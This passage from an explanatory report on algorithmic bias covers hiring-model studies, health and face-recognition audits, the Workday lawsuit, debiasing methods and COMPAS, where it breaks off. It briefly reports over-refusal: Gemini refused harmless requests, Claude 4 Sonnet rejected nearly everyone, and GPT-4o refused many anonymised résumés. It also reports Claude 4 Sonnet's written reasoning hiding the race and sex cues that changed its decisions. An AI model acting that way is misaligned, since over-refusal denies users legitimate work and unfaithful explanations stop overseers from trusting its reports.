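Gao and colleagues think the change came from later training, with developers first overcorrecting a bias learned from text and then moving closer to neutrality. This would fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback improved associations with African Americans when the prompt named them. But Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after such training, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. Results also varied within the Llama family. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the largest advantage for Black names, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had no clear gap.

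The realism of the prompt also matters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), in its review of conflicting studies, cites Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The review also describes an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Averaging over men and women could hide the penalty for Black men.

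The same model can favor women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated women as more qualified. Yet they recommended lower pay for women, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. The wording of a job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that most recent studies find a preference for women, but cites one in which ChatGPT's evaluations repeated the gendered framing of advertisements in male-dominated fields, which stressed leadership and technical skill.

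Part of the disagreement may also come from whether the models judged candidates one at a time or against each other. Among the models Bai and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus made the most stereotyped choices between two people. Claude 3 Haiku, from the same family, had the largest preference for women when Gao and colleagues showed it one profile at a time. A model could accept slightly more women for interviews and still suggest the man when it has to choose between a man and a woman to lead.

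Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning can change a model's bias considerably, so an employer who leaves it on might get different results from the same model. Because the profiles differed only in names, an equal acceptance rate would not rule out a penalty for dialect in a cover letter or interview transcript. Hofmann and colleagues tested for dialect bias in models only up to GPT-4, so we can't tell from their results whether that penalty has also changed in newer models.

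## Studies of systems in use

Experiments with invented résumés show how a model can behave, but not how an organisation's use of it affects people. Studies of deployed systems come closer to showing this, although researchers rarely get all the data they need. In one of the best-documented cases, from US health care, researchers had access to a commercial algorithm's scores and the medical records of the patients it scored.

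### Predicting cost instead of need

US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. They and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool with data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

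The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the gap does not depend only on how doctors record diagnoses.

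The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because equally sick Black patients cost less, an accurate forecast of cost understated their need. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

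To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so it measures the size of the disparity rather than what a better model could achieve.

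The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients who received the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
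| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending, which matters if the programme is partly meant to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the model alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and the paper does not report whether patients later received different care.

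Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three outcomes from only 1,024 patient records. The method can find a better outcome only if a developer has recorded one. Recording one is harder in criminal justice, where predictive policing software forecasts recorded crime and researchers usually judge COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, by new arrests.

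### Error rates in commercial face analysis

With face analysis, critics have mostly suspected that the training data shows too few people from some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, the products misclassified these shares of each group:

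| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines its error rate as the share of a product's answers that are wrong, but its totals add up only if the figures are the share of each group that was misclassified. The overall rates hide most of the difference between groups. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time, yet it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Separate figures for sex and skin type would also not show that Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

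The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were more consistent. In this group, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The error rate for lighter-skinned women is imprecise because the group included only about 27 of them, but picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

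The companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm that it lacked darker-skinned women. They also warn that skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training pictures.

Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in 2018, reporting the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to improve. But without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we don't know whether they had improved too. The retest used the same portraits as the first audit, and the companies could have tuned their products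 on them.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition is meant to identify a person, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In a search, the software compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces and gives each pair a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between a person who isn't in the gallery and someone who is. Systems usually apply one threshold to everyone, so if an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group gets more false positives.

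The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it found that most had different error rates for different demographic groups. Large differences remain in some newer results. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025), the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women.

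Those ratios partly reflect who was in the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a search has more chances of a false match when the gallery contains more people who resemble the person being searched for. If false matches occurred only between women from the same region, and their rate rose in proportion to the number of such women in the gallery, the ratios per comparison would be roughly 60 for East Asian women (200 × 27,994/94,115) and 50 for West African women (19 × 27,994/10,675). The gallery would then explain much of the difference between 200 and 19, but little of the gap between either group and Eastern European women. A ratio also does not show how common errors are, and it can be large because the lower rate is close to zero.

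NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that too few people from a group in the training data can cause differences in false positives between groups. Failures to match two pictures of the same person depend more on photography. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle.

False face recognition matches can lead to arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these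 cases, because the number of undocumented wrongful arrests and the total number of searches are unknown.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Rite Aid had also used poor pictures and badly trained staff, and had deployed the system mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would have led to more false accusations against non-white customers, because the company put more of them under surveillance.

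### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting software is a common example of a model learning from biased past decisions, but the public evidence consists mainly of one news report. That report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They told Reuters that a team began work in 2014 on models that rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

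By 2015, according to these sources, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure the models would not use other proxies for gender. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

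The sources said that, besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The report therefore does not establish that any woman lost a job because of it.

It also leaves the mechanism unclear. A shortage of women among past applicants would not by itself teach a model to mark women down. If the models predicted which applicants Amazon hired, and Amazon had hired similar men and women at equal rates, the models would not, on average, penalise the word "women's". A penalty would be more likely if past recruiters had favoured men, or if the models rewarded any résumé that resembled the old ones. Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, and Amazon has not released the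 data that could settle the question.

### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal lawsuit begun in 2023, concerns software that many employers use. According to Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether they are true.

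The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age collective in one, and in the other opposed nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

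Workday argues that employers, not its software, made the decisions. It says the three features at issue came from two different companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the great majority of the 15,000. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

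One of Workday's arguments is that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants, broken down by age, race, sex and disability, at employers with and without each feature.

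### Why outsiders struggle to find the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the health-care bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, the outcome it was predicting and the patients' later health. Most outside auditors can only submit test cases and look at the answers. Microsoft and Face++ returned a label of "male" or "female" without a score, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not see how a different cut-off would have changed the errors. Auditors have also faced legal risks. In 2018, according to Dastin, the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed prosecutors to charge researchers and journalists who tested hiring websites for discrimination. Job applicants may not know that an employer used an algorithm.

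Auditors can test some deployed systems by swapping names, as in the résumé experiments. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

Data on protected attributes is often missing. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records obtained for the lawsuit do not include it. NIST lacks detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents. Its figures for women born in West Africa may therefore not hold for Black Americans, many of whom have mixed ancestry. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type partly because racial categories vary between countries, but they had to infer each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

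Results also go out of date when a company updates its product. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by more than 90% between the two audits. NIST tests prototypes, while a police force or shop may run an older version with a different threshold. Similarity scores can't be compared between developers, and often not between versions of the same product, so a buyer can't simply copy the threshold from a test.

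Even with good measurements, several causes may fit the same data. A face recognition algorithm may confuse East Asian women with one another because its training set contained too few of them, because the network misses the features that distinguish their faces, or because the operator chose a low threshold. As with language models, telling these causes apart would require retraining on more balanced data, in this case with the same gallery and threshold, and usually only the developer can do that.

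How people use a system can also matter more than its training data. The police who arrested Gatlin had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and had no corroborating evidence. A more balanced training set might not have produced a reliable match from that picture and would not have supplied the missing evidence.

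## Tests of technical fixes

Developers can try to reduce a measured bias by changing the training data, changing what the training procedure rewards, editing the numbers inside a trained model, or adjusting its outputs and the way people use it. Most published tests cover one fix, one measure and one or two pairs of groups, so a fix that passes one test may fail another.

### Reweighting and balancing the data

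Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. In the earlier example, a firm's supervisors rated 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women "good". If sex and rating were unrelated, 50 men and 50 women would have been rated "good". For each combination of sex and rating, the developer divides the expected number of records by the actual number, then multiplies each record's error by the result during training.

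| | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men rated good | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Men rated not good | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Women rated good | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Women rated not good | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

When the firm deleted the column for sex, its model selected people who had started programming early, most of whom were men. The weights prevent this because, once they are applied, an early start no longer predicts the rating. Among early starters, the 48 men and 8 women with good ratings now count as 40 + 10 = 50 records, and the 32 men and 12 women with poor ratings also count as 40 + 10 = 50.

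This example is unusually favourable because most proxies, unlike an early start here, carry some real information about the outcome. The weights also remove the whole gap in ratings, which makes sense if the supervisors were prejudiced but is debatable if their ratings were accurate. Replacing a wrong label can work better than reweighting, as when the makers of the health-care algorithm stopped predicting cost alone.

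In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested balancing on photographs. They removed pictures from COCO and imSitu until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. They then trained networks to label the objects or activities, but not the people's sex.

To measure bias, they trained a second model to guess the person's sex from the first network's outputs alone. For comparison, they had a similar model guess from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the network's outputs. Amplification is the difference between the two success rates. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

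| Training data | Sex guessed from labels | Sex guessed from network's outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

A balanced dataset might have 100 women and 100 men, with half of each cooking. Balancing removed most of the information about sex from the labels but did not reduce bias amplification. Wang and colleagues think the cause is cues that nobody labelled, such as children in the background of cooking pictures.

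| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, with a child in the picture | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Not cooking, with a child in the picture | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| All pictures with a child | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Of the 70 pictures with a child, 45 show cooking (64%), compared with 55 of the 130 without one (42%), so a child is a useful clue to cooking. A model that relied on this clue alone would label 50 women and only 20 men as cooking, even though the data is balanced. The developer could also balance the pictures for children, but only after labelling the children, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

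The measure may overstate amplification somewhat, because the second model received graded scores from the network but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and graded scores can hold more information. Balancing also shrank COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, and a shortage of data can make a network rely on weak clues. However, a milder version that kept 15,473 pictures left amplification at 9.7 points, so the small dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

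### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training minimises average error, which gives small groups little influence. Suppose a face dataset has 900 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. One model misclassifies 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, for an average of 12%. Another misclassifies 14% and 16%, for an average of 14.2%. Ordinary training selects the first model, while training that minimises the highest group error selects the second, because its highest group error is 16% instead of 30%.

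To lower the error for the group with the worst results, the developer trains the model for a short time, calculates each group's error, gives more weight to the group with the highest error, and repeats. This can fail with a large network that fits every training example, because no group then has a high training error, even if the model does badly on new pictures from one group. The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that image datasets usually lack this information, and that where it exists, it often records how annotators perceived people.

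A fairness constraint instead builds a fairness measure into the training objective. For example, the developer could minimise

average error + λ × (selection rate for men − selection rate for women)²,

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on equal selection rates.

Wang and colleagues tried a different method, adversarial training, which tries to keep information about sex out of the network. A second network, the critic, learns to guess a person's sex from the numbers the main network computes partway through its work. The main network then learns to minimise

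labelling error − λ × critic's error.

The model scores well when it labels objects correctly and the critic predicts poorly. On the original datasets, this training reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 points on imSitu. It worked slightly better than covering everyone in the COCO pictures with a black box, which left 5.3 points and hid many of the objects.

By the same measure, the correction that Zhao and colleagues designed for their cooking study did not reduce amplification. In a model that labelled both objects and sex, amplification was 13.2 points with the correction and 12.9 without it. The correction had, however, lowered amplification by Zhao and colleagues' own measure.

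*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that 76.8% of the information the adversarial method removes came from the scene rather than the person. COCO pictures contain clues to sex almost everywhere. With each person covered by a rectangle, a classifier shown one picture of a man and one of a woman could still tell which was which 70.8% of the time. Given only the average red, green and blue of each picture, it succeeded 58% of the time, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields.

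Meister and colleagues conclude that removing every clue to a person's sex is largely infeasible, since a network may need some of them to recognise objects. They recommend using methods that take groups into account and reporting results separately for each group. They do not claim that every clue causes unequal performance, and a network that "leaks" information about sex may still label men's and women's pictures equally well.

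### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Editing a trained model avoids the cost of retraining it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, edited word embeddings computed from Google News. Simple arithmetic on these embeddings completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also produces the analogy in the paper's title. Their main method has three steps:

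1. **Find the gender direction.** Subtract "he" from "she", "man" from "woman", and so on for ten pairs. Then find the single direction, g, that best accounts for these differences.
2. **Neutralise.** For each word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", remove the part of its embedding w that lies along g, leaving w − (w · g)g. Then rescale the result to length 1.
3. **Equalise.** Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g and lie equally far to either side. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

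If each word had only two coordinates and the first measured gender, the second step would move a word at (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling would then move it to (0, 1). The researchers also had to decide which words should keep their gender. They listed 218 from dictionary definitions, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the 3 million words and phrases as neutral.

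The edit did well on the measure its designers chose. They generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten online workers to judge each one. The share that most workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19% before the edit to 6% after it. The edit changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician", and it kept legitimate pairs such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

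Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much of the bias remained elsewhere in the embeddings. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one of 300 directions hardly changes the distances between most words, so words with the same stereotype stay close together.

They took the 500 words most biased towards each sex in the original embeddings and used a standard algorithm to sort all 1,000 into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

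| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matched their original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Words whose original bias the classifier predicted | 98.3% | 88.9% |

A second method concentrates gender information in one number during training so that developers can discard that number afterwards. It did no better on the classifier test, where the classifier still predicted the original bias of 96.5% of the words.

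A program that sorts résumés could therefore still learn to favour words typical of men. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the gender information is available, but they did not build such a program to test whether it would change decisions. They also tested the most biased words, for which gender should be easiest to recover. Some of the grouping reflects meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. An edit that scattered all these words would remove stereotypes but also make the embeddings less useful.

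### Instructions and internal edits in language models

Employers who use a commercial language model usually can't edit it, but they can instruct it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared such instructions with an edit to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

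In simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from Meta's public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

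The gaps, which favoured Black candidates and women, stayed about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The internal edit works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each word or part of a word at each of its layers. At every layer, the researchers:

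1. averaged the activations for examples about white people and for matching examples about Black people;
2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread, and rescaled the result to length 1, giving a direction u;
3. measured how far each group's average lies along u, and took the midpoint, b;
4. moved every new activation v to that midpoint along u, leaving its other components alone:

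v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the white average is 4 along the direction u and the Black average is 2, the midpoint is 3, and the edit sets every activation's value along u to 3. The researchers did the same for men and women. Setting the value to zero, as some earlier methods did, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because zero can be far from any value a model normally computes.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to below 1. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, even when the researchers removed the names and signalled race only through membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This suggests that the edit affects something more general than the models' response to names.

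Later studies support the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested five models on Japanese-style résumés. On a ten-point scale, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé, and 0.14 points higher when the prompt told the model to disregard name and sex. The 0.02-point drop could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B showed a small preference for women when given the instruction, but no clear preference without it.

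The same study tested deleting the names. As expected, this removed almost the whole effect, because the men's and women's résumés were then identical. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name. Real résumés also contain other clues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that subtle social and cultural markers produced bias in anonymised résumés across 18 models. Asking for a rationale tended to increase the bias, though the effect varied between models and was not statistically clear.

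*Before a Human Reads the Name* cast five models as a senior recruiter with fairness training. All five still estimated higher average salaries for the male versions of 2,484 résumés. The gap ranged from 1% to 2.8% across this role and an ordinary recruiter role, and the senior role increased it in some models and reduced it in others. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with matching descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only one of four models given the senior role. Much of the gap therefore came from the wording, which an instruction about names would not address.

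These studies tested instructions, roles and anonymised résumés but not the midpoint edit, so the evidence for that edit comes mainly from Karvonen and Marks' own experiments.

### Information that remains after an edit

Changing a language model's answers does not necessarily remove the information behind them, as with word embeddings. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited Llama-2-7B to favour words for the opposite sex. One common method, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, succeeded in 92.6% of cases. Yet a newly trained classifier could recover the original sex from 99.3% of the edited activations, compared with 78.1% before the edit. This may be because the method pushes male and female examples in opposite directions, so the direction of the push indicates the original sex. The paper's own method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 63.3%.

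Information hidden inside a model can matter even if its decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved both groups at almost the same rate. They then calculated the average difference between the two groups' activations, magnified it, and added it to the model's middle layers. This turned nearly all the approvals for applicants with white names into refusals, while the reverse edit had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, applicants with Black names were most affected.

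No lender would make such an edit in normal use. But the researchers also produced racial gaps by retraining a tiny part of the model, and by prompting it, without mentioning race, to favour applicants who resembled past successful borrowers. Gemma 3 12B was also one of the four open models that developed a gap in the realistic hiring test. A model that passes a fairness test on one task can therefore fail on another, and an organisation that adapts it may need to test it again.

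### Adjusting cut-offs

The simplest fixes change how an organisation uses a model's scores without changing the model. In the earlier example, the firm's single cut-off selected 60 men and 40 women. To select 50 of each, the firm could raise the cut-off for men until ten fewer qualify and lower it for women until ten more do. Suppose supervisors had rated six of those ten men and four of those ten women "good".

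| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60 men, 40 women | 50 men, 50 women |
| Good workers missed | 20% of men, 20% of women | 30% of men, 10% of women |
| Wrong predictions | 40 of 200 | 44 of 200 |

Separate cut-offs for men and women equalise selection rates but produce four more errors, and the firm now misses good men three times as often as good women. In this example, no choice of cut-offs equalises both the selection rates and the rates at which the firm misses good candidates. The error counts also depend on the supervisors' ratings, so if those understated women's ability, the new cut-offs may be more accurate. But a US employer could not simply adopt them, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by sex or race on employment tests.

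### Overcorrection and Google's Gemini

A fix can also introduce a bias in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues found that many newer models favour Black candidates, and they write that bias in either direction is undesirable in a hiring tool.

In the best-known case, in February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app found that a request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 could produce Black and Asian people in wartime German uniforms. Similar requests produced non-white versions of America's founders, and the app sometimes refused to show white people at all. Google suspended the app's ability to generate pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the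 model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Developers can produce this kind of variety with hidden instructions, which add words about race or sex to a user's request before it reaches the image generator. A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's race and sex open, so varying them counteracts a stereotype. A request for a soldier in a particular army and year leaves them less open. Raghavan's post did not describe Google's method in detail, but any method that applies the same rule to both requests would risk historical errors in the second. A test that only counted the people shown in each occupation by race and sex would have given the variety a good score without detecting those errors.

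*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently, using 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions concern facts, such as the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. Others concern values, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. The researchers distinguish both kinds from tests that measure only association, such as whether a model links certain jobs with men. Across ten models, they found that recognising when to treat groups differently is a separate skill from avoiding bias, and that existing fixes may make models worse at recognising these cases.

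Developers can look up the answers to factual questions, but for questions about values someone has to decide which differences in treatment are justified, and other people may disagree. A model could score well by matching the views of the people who wrote the test while offending other users.

### What the fixes cost and how far they carry over

The published costs in accuracy vary widely, even for the same method.

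| Fix | Improvement on the chosen measure | Cost on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction from word embeddings | Stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6% | At most 0.4 points on three language tests |
| Balancing COCO | Sex guessed from exact labels fell from 67.7% to 53.2% | Object-labelling score fell from 53.8 to 42.9 |
| Adversarial training on COCO | Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points | Object-labelling score fell from 53.8 to 52.5 |
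| Midpoint edit to language models | Hiring gaps fell below 2.5 points | 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test |
| Nonlinear edit to Llama-2-7B | Recovery of original sex fell from 78.1% to 63.3% | 6.7 points in recognising professions |

Balancing hurt performance largely because it discarded nearly three quarters of the pictures, which reweighting would have kept. The midpoint edit barely lowered Mistral Small 24B's score but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7 points, so a developer can't assume that a fix that does little harm to one model will do little harm to another.

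Instructions were the least reliable fix when the prompt changed. The midpoint edit was much more reliable, but not all edits inside the model are. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier internal edit, by Nguyen and Tan, that removed only about half the bias in two small models and worked poorly with new prompt templates. The midpoint edit may have done better because it acts at every layer and every word, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and prompts.

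Much less evidence exists about other groups. The midpoint edit covered only differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women. To extend it to age or disability, a developer would need new examples for each. The developer would also have to check that the added edits did not damage the model or leave a gap for people who belong to several groups, such as older Black women.

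The choice of measure affected the results at least as much as the choice of method. Word embeddings passed the analogy test but failed the clustering test. When networks were trained on balanced photographs with fair labels, the sex of the people pictured could still be inferred from the networks' outputs. Developers naturally report the measure their fix was built to improve. A more informative test would use a different measure, chosen by someone else and based on the decisions the system will make.

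## What mathematics shows a technical fix cannot settle

A fix that satisfies one fairness measure often fails another, and in some cases no fix can satisfy both. Researchers proved this impossibility in 2016 and 2017, after an argument over COMPAS, a commercial program that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then checked whether police had arrested each person again within two years, and counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

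| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Not arrested again, but rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

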